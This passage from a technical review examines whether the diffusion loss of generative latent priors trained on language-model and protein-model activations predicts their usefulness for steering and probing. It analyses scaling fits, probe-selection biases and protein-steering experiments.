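| 10¹⁷ | 1.103 | 0.346 | 0.354 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.915 | 0.522 | 0.501 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.788 | 0.589 | 0.601 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.701 | 0.614 | 0.669 |
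| Loss floor | 0.520 | 0.630 | 0.811 |

The power laws imply that the score rises by 0.94 per unit decrease in loss from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and by 0.53 from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. From 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ it would rise by 0.29 per unit.

In the first three rows, the line and the curve differ by at most about 0.02, which is probably too small for the test to detect at any one checkpoint. If the scores of individual continuations had a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 100 of them would have a standard error of 0.05. Averaging over several strengths would reduce this somewhat, although each strength uses the same openings. Both the line and the curve can therefore appear to fit the same data well.

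The power law and the straight line diverge for larger models. The largest GLP used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and 10²⁰ is only about five times that. Going from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ would raise the score by 0.025 on the power law and by 0.068 on the straight line. At the floor, the power law predicts a score of 0.63 and the straight line predicts 0.81. Both fits predict that a lower loss is better, but they differ on how much a larger GLP would improve the score, which matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for one.

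The power law seems more plausible near the floor, since even a perfect prior can overcorrect and depends on the steering vector it was given. But the limit of 0.63 is an extrapolation, and it applies to this sentiment vector over this range of steering strengths.

### What the scaling test can support

The experiment supports the trend claim for GLPs trained with one recipe on Llama1B, because loss and steering score improved together across GLPs of several sizes.

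Luo and colleagues haven't established the equal-loss claim, but their data could test it. The usual estimate implies that, at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the smallest GLP would have trained on about 330 million activations and the largest on about 50 million. They could compare the steering scores of checkpoints like these that have the same loss.

Comparing diffusion models trained with the same amount of compute would show whether loss helps predict steering performance beyond what compute already predicts. If it does, the models with lower loss should steer better.

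The forecasting claim remains untested because the fits describe existing checkpoints. A test would fit the curves without the largest models and then predict those models' scores. The two fits disagree, which suggests that the choice of curve would affect the predictions.

The GLPs in the main test all share a design, so that test doesn't show whether loss is a good basis for choosing between designs. The single-layer and multi-layer versions allow a limited comparison, because both can be tested on the same middle layer. Luo and colleagues compare how the two versions' loss, steering and probing scores improve with training, and calculate how much more computation one needs to match the other. Comparing their steering scores at equal loss would better test whether loss is a good basis for choosing between them.

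Luo and colleagues nevertheless kept the word "reliably" in the abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference. On their project page, they call the loss "a reasonable proxy" for steering and probing performance, which is more cautious and fits the steering evidence better.

### Can any prompt produce a steered activation?

The usual explanation for GLP's benefit is that it returns steered activations to the manifold, the region that ordinary activations occupy. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a strict version of the idea that steering moves activations out of this region. It shows that, almost surely, no prompt could make the host model produce exactly the steered activation without intervention.

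A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the possible prompts form a countable set, and so do the activations they produce. The space of activations is continuous, and a countable set of points in it has no volume. Adding a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution to an activation therefore gives, with probability 1, an activation that no prompt produces.

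People calculate real steering vectors from the host model's own activations, so the vectors aren't random. For this case, Mishra and colleagues take two different prompts and define g as the squared distance between the activation from one prompt and the steered activation from the other, treated as a function of the model's parameters. When the model uses smooth activation functions, g is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the parameters where g isn't zero. Since training starts from random parameters, the probability that the two activations match exactly is zero. They rely on earlier work to extend this result from random parameters to trained ones.

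This proof covers difference-of-means vectors calculated from at least two prompts per side. Even if someone designed a vector to force a match at one token, the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

They also tested three small chat models with vectors for refusal and for an evil persona. Their search algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the activation, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token for every steered activation. The nearest match was usually the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour when they ran it.

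The theorem concerns only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave open whether steered activations might lie very close to ones that some prompt could produce. The proof also doesn't cover quantised models, which store numbers at low precision, although an experiment with one such model gave similar results.

For GLP, the more important limit is that the counting argument applies to corrected activations too. GLP's output depends on continuous random noise, so it will almost surely fall outside the countable set of activations that prompts can produce. Weak steering that works and strong steering that produces nonsense both move activations outside this set, so being outside it can't explain why one works better. GLP is designed to meet a looser standard, producing activations that are reasonably probable under the distribution of ordinary ones.

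### Does steering need typical activations?

Mishra and colleagues also found that similar behaviour can come from quite different activations. They put up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before a new harmful question. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Steering can evidently get the behaviour without matching the activations that a prompt would produce.

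Luo and colleagues' results on Llama8B are the main evidence that more typical activations improve steering. At the same fluency, text steered with GLP expressed the intended concept more strongly, whether that was a sentiment, an autoencoder feature or a persona. The improvement was largest under strong steering, where activations should be least typical.

A small study with a different design found no such benefit. *Learned activation priors for steering GPT-2 small*, which is undated and not peer-reviewed, trained several models on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, including flow-matching priors of 16 and 60 million parameters. It compared them with a hard clamp, which sets the activation's value along the concept direction to the target and makes no further correction. Each model learned its training task well, but none beat the clamp on language-model quality at the same value along the concept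 direction.

The main comparison used a flow model that could change the activation but not the concept value. In one test, it recovered 77% of the damage, above the study's 25% threshold. But the host's prediction error was 0.006 nats higher than with the clamp (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.011). The clamp raised the error by only 0.003 to 0.054 nats, so a learned prior had little to repair.

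This doesn't directly contradict the GLP results, because the host model and the priors were much smaller and the steering did far less damage than it did at the strengths where GLP helped most. But it shows that succeeding at the training task isn't enough to make a prior useful for steering. The comparison is stricter in one respect, because it holds the concept value fixed, so a prior can't improve fluency by weakening the steering. Repeating Luo and colleagues' scaling test with this control would show more clearly how much a lower loss helps.

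### Later flow models for steering

Two later methods also use flows to steer language models, but their main results don't relate steering scores to a generative loss.

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow-matching loss like GLP's, but its model also takes a written description, such as "Be helpful", as input. The model can therefore determine the edit without a separate steering vector. It moves an activation part of the way towards noise using a description of the current behaviour, then moves it back using a description of the desired one. Unlike GLP's correction, this procedure follows the learned flow in both directions and adds no fresh noise.

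UniSteer was trained separately for each of three hosts, using about 270,000 source examples. It produced the strongest persona traits on all three. On AxBench, a benchmark of specific concepts, it scored 0.74 and 0.68 on two Qwen hosts, where the best competing method scored 0.56 and 0.60. On a small Llama host it scored 0.36, below the competitor's 0.42. These comparisons show that a flow model can steer well, but not whether a lower loss would have made it steer better, because each host has only one finished UniSteer model and the lowest achievable loss differs between hosts.

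The average loss may also fail to show whether a model like UniSteer uses the descriptions it is given. A description such as "Be sycophantic" may explain only a small part of the variation among activations, so a model that ignored every description could have nearly the same loss as one that used them, yet be unable to steer. Shi and colleagues also use the flow model to classify texts, by choosing the label that lets it reconstruct a text's activation most accurately. UniSteer achieved AUCs of 0.88 to 0.92 on a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. A model that ignored the labels would reconstruct each activation equally well under both, so its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

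*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) drops the generative objective altogether. Its method, FLAS, also moves an activation through several small steps guided by a written concept, but it learns these steps by minimizing the host model's next-token loss on examples of the desired text. This objective doesn't directly reward typical activations. On AxBench concepts absent from training, FLAS scored 1.015 out of 2 with a two-billion-parameter Gemma host, against 0.762 for describing the concept in the prompt. With a nine-billion-parameter host, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091. These scores combine concept strength, fluency and instruction following, so FLAS didn't score higher by neglecting the user's request.

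Jin and colleagues plot performance against the number of training concepts instead of the loss. The score rose steadily from 9 concepts to 16,000 and passed prompting's score somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. Enlarging the flow network from one block to three changed the score from 1.015 to 0.996, which is within the noise.

Even though the next-token loss is so close to the intended use, it helped to add a penalty that discourages the method from moving activations in similar directions for different concepts. The score on new concepts was 1.015 with this penalty and 0.932 when training minimised the next-token loss alone.

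## Does a lower diffusion loss give hidden units that match human concepts?

In Luo and colleagues' probing results, as in their steering results, GLPs with a lower loss score higher. But the trend is clearest at a noise level they did not use when comparing GLP with other methods, and how they chose which units to test could explain part of the trend.

### How the probing test works

GLP isn't trained to represent human concepts, so any match between a meta-neuron and a concept is a by-product. To look for such matches, Luo and colleagues used 113 yes/no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled to test SAEs. The tasks cover general language understanding, geography, public figures, biology and mathematics. For example, one task is to decide whether an athlete plays baseball, and another is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another.

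For each example, the researchers recorded the meta-neurons for the host model's activation at the last token. They then looked for the single best meta-neuron for each task.

1. On the training examples, calculate each meta-neuron's average for the "yes" examples and for the "no" examples. Shortlist the meta-neurons with the largest differences.
2. Fit a logistic regression to each shortlisted meta-neuron on its own.
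3. Keep the one with the highest AUC on a separate set of validation examples.
4. Report its AUC on a third set, the test examples.

The third set matters because, among hundreds of candidates, a few will do well on the validation examples by luck that won't carry over to new examples. The regression has little effect on the AUC, which depends only on how the examples are ranked. With only one input, the regression can only preserve or reverse the meta-neuron's ranking.

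### GLP against the alternatives

For the comparison with other methods, Luo and colleagues used a noise level of t = 0.1 and shortlisted 512 candidates per task. The raw layer output is the activation that both GLP and the SAE take as input. The raw MLP neurons are hidden units of the host model, just before that output.

| Source of features | Llama1B: features available | Llama1B: AUC | Llama8B: features available | Llama8B: AUC |
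|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 16,384 | 0.70 | 131,072 | 0.76 |
| Raw layer output | 2,048 | 0.77 | 4,096 | 0.77 |
| Raw MLP neurons | 8,192 | 0.79 | 14,336 | 0.82 |
| GLP | 196,608 | 0.84 | 98,304 | 0.87 |

GLP leads the best alternative, the host's own neurons, by 0.05 on both hosts. The SAE does worse than the neurons, even though its purpose is to isolate concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found that SAE features did slightly worse than raw activations.

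The GLP for Llama1B scores higher than the raw neurons of Llama8B, 0.84 against 0.82. Luo and colleagues suggest that someone who wants interpretable units could train a GLP instead of enlarging the language model. This GLP has 3.3 billion parameters, though, so it and Llama1B together are still more than half the size of Llama8B. It is also far larger than the SAE in the same comparison, which has 0.1 billion parameters.

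To find out whether the diffusion loss predicts the probe score, we have to compare GLPs with one another, because the host's neurons have no diffusion loss and the SAE's loss is on a different scale.

### How the score changes with the loss

The scaling test used the same Llama1B GLPs as the steering test, at many points in their training. Luo and colleagues raised the noise level to t = 0.5 and cut the shortlist to one candidate per GLP layer. The average AUC rose with the training computation C, and they fitted the curve

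f(C) = 1.00 − 8.01 C^(−0.085)

They also fitted a straight line to the AUC as a function of the loss, as they had for steering. None of the curves levelled off, which they take as a sign that more computation would raise the scores.

The exponent here, 0.085, is almost exactly half the exponent in the power law for the loss, 0.169. Combining the two power laws therefore gives a simple relation:

1 − AUC ≈ 0.38 √(excess loss)

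Halving the distance from a perfect AUC would require cutting the excess loss to a quarter of its current value, which by these fits takes about 3,500 times as much computation. The table gives the values from the two power laws and from a straight line fitted to the first three rows.

| Computation (FLOPs) | Loss | AUC from the power law | AUC from a straight line in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
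| 10¹⁷ | 1.103 | 0.713 | 0.711 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.915 | 0.764 | 0.767 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.804 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.701 | 0.840 | 0.829 |
| Loss floor | 0.520 | 1.000 | 0.883 |

The power laws imply that each further drop in the loss would help steering less than the previous one, but would help probing more. The probing AUC rises by 0.27 per unit drop in loss between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and would rise by 0.40 per unit between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. A developer therefore can't tell from the loss alone how useful a lower loss would be.

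The limit of 1.00 is hard to believe. It would mean that, for each of the 113 tasks, a perfectly trained GLP had a single unit that never ranked a "no" above a "yes". A GLP unit can only use what is in the activation, and a probe that reads the whole Llama1B activation reaches an AUC of 0.92. A more flexible probe might score higher, but surely not 1.00 on every task. The AUC must level off somewhere, even if the GLPs trained so far are too small to show where. The straight line stays below 0.92, but that doesn't make it right. The two fits differ by at most 0.003 up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the measured scores could hardly distinguish them.

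### The trend is cleaner where the input is noisier

Luo and colleagues ran the scaling test at both noise levels. They found a cleaner trend at t = 0.5 than at t = 0.1, and say this is why they feature t = 0.5. They hypothesize that identifying and retaining the concepts in an activation is harder for GLP when the input is noisier, so better-trained models stand out more.

The way the activation is mixed with noise makes this plausible. After rescaling, the two have the same variance in each coordinate. At t = 0.5 they contribute equally to the input, but at t = 0.1 the activation contributes 81 times as much variance as the noise. Suppose one coordinate separates two equally common classes with an AUC of 0.92, and its values within each class are Gaussian. At t = 0.1 its AUC is still 0.92, so even a poorly trained GLP receives nearly all the information in the clean activation. At t = 0.5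 the AUC falls to 0.79. To do better, GLP has to combine many coordinates that carry the same concept, so that the noise partly averages out, and it learns to do this in training.

This also suggests that the trend at t = 0.5 may arise just because GLP has become better at removing noise, which can raise a meta-neuron's AUC without any concept becoming more concentrated in a single unit. The loss measures how well GLP removes noise, so it would be unsurprising if the loss predicted this kind of increase. But a researcher looking for concepts already has the clean activation, and has no reason to add that much noise unless it produces better probes. Luo and colleagues treat the noise level as a setting to tune, and presumably chose t = 0.1 for the comparison with other methods because it gave higher scores.

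The evidence that loss predicts probing performance is therefore strongest at a setting that makes differences between GLPs easy to see. The relation is less regular at the setting used to compare GLPs with other methods, possibly because the loss is an average over noise levels. Plotting the AUC at t = 0.1 against the excess loss at t = 0.1 would show whether the averaging causes this. If the trend were still irregular, the loss would be a poor predictor of performance for the probes people would actually use.

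### Which units the scaling test follows

Luo and colleagues describe in one sentence how they selected units for the scaling test. They "anchor at the last checkpoint" and keep one candidate per layer, then choose the best by validation AUC. This apparently means they picked each layer's candidate using the fully trained GLP and then measured the same unit at earlier points in training.

Choosing a unit at the end of training and following it back through earlier checkpoints could make the improvement during training look larger than it is. Suppose one unit's AUC for detecting baseball falls from 0.80 early in training to 0.75 at the end, while another's rises from 0.70 to 0.85. The second unit improves by 0.15, but the best available AUC rises by only 0.05. Choosing the best unit again at each checkpoint would remove this bias.

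Comparing only fully trained GLPs also removes it, but the comparison then favors deeper models. The GLPs for Llama1B have 3, 6, 12 or 24 layers, so with one candidate per layer, the smallest has three candidates for each task and the largest has 24. The best of 24 will usually beat the best of three, even if the layers of both models are equally good on average.

If the candidates' true AUCs varied independently around the same mean, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of three would on average be 0.025 above that mean and the best of 24 would be 0.058 above it. The difference, 0.033, is about as large as the fitted curve's whole gain between a full training run of the smallest GLP (0.785) and one of the largest (0.817). The real difference is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers of one network tend to carry similar information and their candidates won't vary independently.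 The larger model really would have a better unit because of its depth, not its lower loss, so unlike validation luck, this advantage would persist on the test examples.

Depth can't explain a rise within a single training run, because the number of layers stays the same. But Luo and colleagues fitted their power law to the checkpoints that performed best at each compute budget. Larger budgets typically favor larger models, so the fitted curve can combine the effects of training and depth.

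To argue that the number of features doesn't matter, they point out that GLP beats the SAE both on Llama1B, where GLP has more features, and on Llama8B, where it has fewer. This is good evidence that GLP doesn't win only by having more units to choose from. But the comparison is with a different kind of network and uses a shortlist of 512, so it doesn't show that a 24-layer GLP gains nothing from having eight times as many candidates as a 3-layer one.

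They also checked the shortlisting method by fitting probes to every raw feature of both hosts instead of the top 512, and the average AUCs were identical to two decimals. That check covers the raw layer outputs and MLP neurons but not the meta-neurons. The method ranks units by the difference between their two averages, so a unit with a large difference and a very large spread can displace a more precise one. The more precise unit will probably still be on a shortlist of 512, but it is lost when the shortlist has only one place per layer.

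The paper reports no scaling test in which every GLP had the same number of candidate units. One could run such a test on the existing models by taking three layers from each, or by shortlisting 512 units from each whole model, as in the comparison with other methods. In their protein study, Hinjos and Urcelay train GLPs with 3 to 24 blocks but report their main results for the 24-block model, so depth is constant across those results.

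### Concentrating information without adding any

A dense probe uses all the features at once, so it can detect a concept that is spread over many of them. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with dense probes, using the validation examples to choose GLP's best layer.

| Source of features | Llama1B: one feature | Llama1B: all features | Llama8B: one feature | Llama8B: all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
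| SAE | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Raw layer output | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Raw MLP neurons | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| GLP | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

GLP's advantage disappears. A dense probe on its meta-neurons does no better than one on the activations it started from.

This is roughly what one should expect. The meta-neurons are calculated from an activation and random noise, so they can't contain anything about the text that the activation lacks. But GLP can change the form of the information. Suppose a concept is present whenever the sum of two independent Gaussian coordinates is positive. Either coordinate alone has an AUC of 0.83, while a hidden unit that adds them has an AUC of 1. A dense probe on the two coordinates can do the same addition and also scores 1, so the hidden unit adds no information, but it makes the concept readable from a single number.

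The gap between the one-feature score and the all-features score measures how spread out the concepts are. GLP roughly halves this gap, from 0.15 for the raw layer output to 0.08 on Llama1B, and from 0.17 to 0.07 on Llama8B. The SAE does worse on both scores, since its best single features are no better than the raw ones and its dense probes score lower, which suggests that the reconstruction loses some of the information or makes it harder to extract.

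Luo and colleagues write in the lay summary of their ICML paper that the meta-model holds "cleaner versions" of the host's signals that respond more sharply to specific concepts. The results support the claim about sharper responses better than the claim about cleaner signals. GLP is useful to someone who wants to pick out and examine a single unit. Someone who has labelled examples and only wants an accurate classifier gains nothing from it, and can train a dense probe on the raw activations with a fraction of the compute.

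Dense-probe scores also rose as the GLPs received more training computation, and the trend was again cleaner with the noisier input. Concentration of concepts into single units can't explain that rise, because a dense probe doesn't need it. Better noise removal could, and it would raise the one-unit scores as well. A more direct test of the claim that meta-neurons "increasingly isolate concepts" would track the difference between the dense and one-unit scores at each checkpoint. If the difference shrank as the loss fell, concepts would be concentrating in single units.

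### How well the units match their concepts

GLP's probe scores are averages over the 113 tasks, and the best unit's score varies widely from task to task. In the GLP for Llama8B, the best unit for baseball has an AUC of 0.99, and the best one for contradiction has 0.74.

A unit can also separate a task's examples without representing the concept the task is named after. To check this, Luo and colleagues ran about 16,000 web documents through the model and looked at the three that activated each unit most strongly. For the baseball unit, all three were about baseball. For the contradiction unit, they included an article disputing Henry Kissinger's view of the Vietnam War and a complaint about yellow pollen from someone who otherwise loves yellow. These documents express disagreement or contrast, which is not quite the same as contradiction, where two statements can't both be true.

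The project page by Luo and colleagues shows a less convincing case. The task is entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. The top three documents for its best unit are an explanation of a bean-based diet, a page of definitions about soil treatment and a description of a Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles fan website. A reader who saw only these documents would be unlikely to guess "entailment". Perhaps the unit responds to explanatory text.

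The probing test uses labels to find the unit, so it can show that a good unit exists for a known concept. Discovering concepts that nobody has labelled would require starting from a unit and describing what it represents, and there are only a few worked examples of this. Luo and colleagues show these examples for a single trained GLP, so it remains unknown whether a lower loss makes units easier to describe.

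### The single-layer and multi-layer models

All the GLPs in the scaling test share one design. The only other version is the multi-layer GLP, trained on all 16 layers of Llama1B. Both versions have the same loss floor on middle-layer activations if they rescale the activations in the same way.

Luo and colleagues plot an exchange rate, meaning how much more computation one version needs to match the other. Comparing the rates for loss and probe score could test the equal-loss claim across designs. Suppose the multi-layer GLP needed four times as much computation to reach a given loss. If it also needed four times as much to reach the corresponding probe score, equal loss would go with equal scores. If it needed only twice as much for the probe score, it would have the higher score at equal loss, and choosing between the two versions by loss would undervalue it. This could happen because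 a model trained on activations from 16 layers might represent a concept more distinctly. Luo and colleagues don't discuss whether the rates agree.

In their measurements, the multi-layer GLP's Fréchet distance from real middle-layer activations is 0.66, between those of the single-layer GLPs with three layers (0.68) and six layers (0.61), which makes these three models a useful comparison. If the multi-layer GLP found concepts no better than the other two, with the same number of candidates for each, that would be some evidence that the quality of the fit matters more than how a model achieved it. The test would still be narrow, because the multi-layer and single-layer GLPs share a training objective and nearly all of their architecture.

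## Does the result hold for protein models?

Hinjos and Urcelay replicated two parts of the original GLP result in protein models. The loss falls predictably as computation increases, and a trained GLP is useful for both probing and steering. But they didn't test whether a lower loss makes a GLP more useful, because they probed and steered with only one GLP per host. In one case in their steering experiment, a correction brought the loss back down without improving the finished protein.

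A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 standard kinds. Their order determines how the chain folds and what it does. A protein language model learns from databases of natural proteins to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain.

The hosts are two versions of one such model, ESM-2, with 8 million and 650 million parameters. Each position in the chain (a residue) has an activation of 320 numbers in the smaller host and 1,280 in the larger. The GLPs use the same loss and kind of MLP blocks as the original.

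### Loss and sample quality across eight GLPs

For the smaller host, Hinjos and Urcelay trained eight GLPs, combining four depths with two amounts of data.

| Training activations | Blocks | Computation (FLOPs) | Loss | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3 | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.017 | 4.27 |
| 100 million | 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.989 | 4.28 |
| 100 million | 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.956 | 3.97 |
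| 100 million | 24 | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.924 | 3.88 |
| 500 million | 3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.946 | 3.54 |
| 500 million | 6 | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.902 | 3.52 |
| 500 million | 12 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.863 | 3.23 |
| 500 million | 24 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.835 | 2.58 |

The eight losses fall on one curve when plotted against computation, so the loss depends on the total computation and hardly at all on how it is divided between depth and data.

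The fitted curve has an exponent of 0.056, compared with 0.169 for the GLPs trained on Llama1B. This doesn't necessarily mean that GLPs improve more slowly on proteins, because the exponent depends heavily on the estimated loss floor. The largest run used only 36 times as much computation as the smallest, which Hinjos and Urcelay consider too narrow a range to estimate that floor. The first and last losses in the table imply an exponent of about 0.055 if the floor is zero, but about 0.16 if it is 0.6.

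The Fréchet distances do not follow the loss as closely. The 24-block GLP trained on 100 million activations has a lower loss than the 3-block GLP trained on 500 million (0.924 against 0.946), but its samples are further from real activations (3.88 against 3.54). With 500 million activations, going from three blocks to six lowers the loss by 0.044 but the distance by only 0.02. Each configuration has only one run, so small differences may be noise. Still, all four GLPs trained on more data produced better samples than any of the four trained on less. The equal-loss claim looks doubtful, at least for sample quality.

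### Probing with one GLP per host

The probing and steering results all come from 24-block GLPs. For probing, Hinjos and Urcelay used 110 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. Each concept is a label on individual residues, such as belonging to a particular domain or forming a disulfide bond. The method was similar to the one used on Llama. The negative examples came from the same proteins as the positive ones, so a unit couldn't score well just by identifying the protein.

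They also tested ten continuous properties of whole proteins, such as molecular weight and hydrophobicity (how strongly a protein repels water). Each property's score is the Spearman correlation between the property and a prediction of it made from one unit's average activation.

| Source of features | Concepts, 8M host (AUC) | Concepts, 650M host (AUC) | Properties, 8M host (correlation) | Properties, 650M host (correlation) |
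|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLP | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.555 |
| SAE | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.602 | 0.569 |
| Host's MLP neurons | 0.877 | 0.850 | 0.563 | 0.373 |
| Raw residual stream | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.478 | 0.373 |

GLP beats every alternative on the discrete concepts for both hosts. It is ahead of the SAE on 104 of the 110 concepts for the smaller host and 105 for the larger. On the continuous properties, GLP leads for the smaller host, but the SAE is slightly ahead for the larger one, with overlapping confidence intervals. GLP also had more candidate units, because they came from three noise levels.

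Two further tests checked whether the winning meta-neurons contained information that the SAE lacked. The first used linear regression to predict each winning meta-neuron from all 10,240 SAE features. The regression explained a median of 76% of the variance on the smaller host and 73% on the larger, so the SAE's features already contained most of what these units represent.

The second test trained probes on 2 to 20 SAE features. These probes matched the single meta-neuron's AUC on 94 of the 104 concepts where GLP had won on the smaller host, and on 101 of 105 on the larger. On the smaller host, two features were enough for the signal that directs a protein to the chloroplast, while beta strands, which are stretches of chain that can line up into sheets, needed 20. Where 20 features weren't enough, the probes typically fell short by about 0.004. As on Llama, GLP's advantage is therefore mostly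 that it concentrates in one meta-neuron what the SAE spreads across several features.

We can't tell from these results whether probing improves as the loss falls, because the loss floors differ between hosts. The GLP for the larger host has a higher loss than the one for the smaller host (0.877 against 0.835), and it scores better on concepts but worse on properties.

The existing models would allow a direct test, because the two 24-block GLPs for the smaller host have different losses (0.924 and 0.835) but the same number of meta-neurons. Comparing their probe scores would avoid the problem in the Llama test, where deeper models had more candidate units.

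### The loss of a model and the loss of an activation

The steering experiment uses the diffusion loss differently. For a fixed model and activation h, averaging the squared error over only the noise e and the noise level t gives that activation its own loss, ℓ(h).

The pretraining loss is the average of ℓ(h) over ordinary activations, and it lets us compare models on the same data. We can also use ℓ(h) to compare activations under the same model, and Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss on an activation could flag it as unusual. Du and colleagues similarly note that a language model's loss on one particular answer has the same form as the pretraining loss but isn't equal to it.

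A low ℓ(h) doesn't guarantee that an activation is typical, however. Suppose the data are standard Gaussian and the model is perfect. Averaging over e and t then gives a loss per coordinate of

(π/4)(1 + h²)

For ordinary data h² averages 1, so the loss averages 1.57. An activation with every coordinate at zero has half that loss, though ordinary data with 320 coordinates is almost never like this. So an activation that is unusual because it is too close to the mean will have an unusually low loss.

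### Steering protein properties

Hinjos and Urcelay steered the smaller host towards higher or lower hydrophobicity, electric charge and instability. They followed the approach of *Steering Protein Language Models* (2025), computing DiffMean vectors from proteins that score high and low for each property. Their procedure rewrites an existing protein in 30 rounds of four steps each.

1. Hide a random 10% of the residues and run the host up to its fourth layer.
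2. Add the steering vector at the hidden positions and rescale each activation to its original length.
3. Correct these activations with GLP, starting from t = 0.7.
4. Let the host finish its computation, and sample a new amino acid for each hidden position.

The control skips step 3. The measured effect is the change from steering up minus the change from steering down, with 40 starting proteins in each direction.

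When the steering vector was about a quarter as long as a typical activation, its effect on hydrophobicity was 0.08 without the GLP correction, which is indistinguishable from zero. With the correction, the effect was 1.58, or about 3.5 times the standard deviation among natural proteins. Charge and instability also responded much more strongly with GLP at this strength.

Subtracting the two directions matters because the correction changes hydrophobicity even without steering. With the correction, proteins that started with low hydrophobicity gained 1.15 and those that started high gained 0.54. Without it, the first group gained 0.35 and the second lost 0.28, so both moved towards the middle. A prior that pulls activations towards typical values can evidently introduce its own bias, in this case towards proteins with more leucine and valine.

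Hinjos and Urcelay also tested the correction without generating a protein. Steering real held-out activations for hydrophobicity raised their average loss from 0.869 to 1.743 at the greatest strength, and a single correction pass lowered it to 0.944. The pass removed more than 90% of the increase at every strength. This is good evidence that the correction works as designed, but they used the same GLP to correct the activations and to calculate the loss, so the result isn't an independent test of how realistic the activations were.

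### A restored loss without a better protein

The improvement in the loss didn't last. When Hinjos and Urcelay ran the finished proteins back through the host, the activations from the corrected proteins were no more on-manifold than those from the uncorrected ones. They don't give the losses for this comparison.

This outcome makes sense because a corrected activation lasts only until the host selects an amino acid. That step reduces 320 numbers to one of 20 letters, and the host computes entirely new activations from those letters in the next round.

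Predicted foldability didn't improve either, as measured by pTM, the structure predictor ESMFold's confidence score (0 to 1) for a protein's overall shape. The rewriting procedure alone reduced the average pTM of six groups of proteins from 0.37–0.65 to 0.23–0.32. Adding steering or the correction barely changed this.

Hinjos and Urcelay attribute the damage to the amount of rewriting and to the decoder, the procedure that chooses the new amino acids. Thirty rounds at 10% replace about 96% of residues at least once, but foldability stayed within the natural range only when up to about 15% were replaced. They also tried a beam search that makes a fixed number of single substitutions and prefers those to which the host assigns high probability. With 50 substitutions, it preserved more of the structure than the original procedure (pTM of 0.41 versus 0.29) but changed hydrophobicity much less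 (an effect of 0.51 versus 3.99).

This explanation is convincing for foldability, since most of the damage occurs without GLP, but less complete for the failure to stay on-manifold. GLP corrects each residue separately, so it can produce activations that are individually typical but don't belong together in one protein. A prior that modelled several positions jointly might do better, and changing only the decoder can't rule that out.

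### Mixed results for structural motifs

A second set of experiments tested whether fixing one SAE feature at a chosen value could produce four structures. The experiments started from short random sequences and resampled every position in each round.

Only helices improved consistently. With no feature fixed, the correction raised the fraction of residues in helices from 0.54 to 0.77, so much of this gain came from GLP's bias toward helices rather than from steering. The correction usually reduced the fraction of residues in beta strands, which at the highest setting was 0.06 with GLP and 0.11 without.

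The detector counted long single helices as coiled coils, which are helices wound around each other. This explains the apparent increase in coiled coils from 6% to 33% at the highest setting. No sequence contained a complete zinc finger, a small structure held together by a metal ion. The SAE feature for zinc fingers was the best of the four at detecting its structure, so how accurately a feature detected a structure didn't predict its usefulness for steering.

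Hinjos and Urcelay suggest that helices are easier because they depend mainly on nearby residues. The other three structures require particular residues far apart in the chain to fit together, and adjusting each position separately can't arrange that.

### Degraded proteins can have a low loss

Even a low loss on the finished proteins might not have meant they were better. In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 without a GLP correction. In one example, strong steering for solubility produced a chain made entirely of glycine. The solubility classifier scored it 0.99, but ESMFold predicted its structure with low confidence.

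They measured how far each protein's activations were from the natural mean by summing the squared standardised coordinates. As steering grew stronger, this sum fell from 1,232 to about 600, roughly the value for random amino-acid sequences. The activations had become atypical by moving too close to the mean, as in the Gaussian example.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a GLP and used it to calculate the negative log-likelihood of the activations for 4,400 sequences. This had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the distance measure. Since the distance falls as proteins degrade, the correlation implies that degraded proteins often have a lower negative log-likelihood. The researchers don't draw this conclusion, and the correlation was as low as 0.33 within one steering setting. But the overall correlation is still a reason not to treat a low loss as proof of a good protein. Their filter instead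 rejects proteins whose activations are too close to the mean. For one set of solubility-steered proteins, it kept 16% and raised average structural confidence from 0.40 to 0.65.

The host model's own loss can also be low for reasons unrelated to whether a protein works. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) found that ESM-2 assigns unusually high likelihoods to sequences with repeated motifs. The repetition makes each residue easier to predict.

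Training a model to lower its loss on a single protein can still be useful. *One protein is all you need* (2024) trains a protein model further on the protein of interest and reports that this can improve predictions about it. Steering instead changes the activation or the protein while the model stays fixed, so a lower loss may only mean that the new input is easier to predict.

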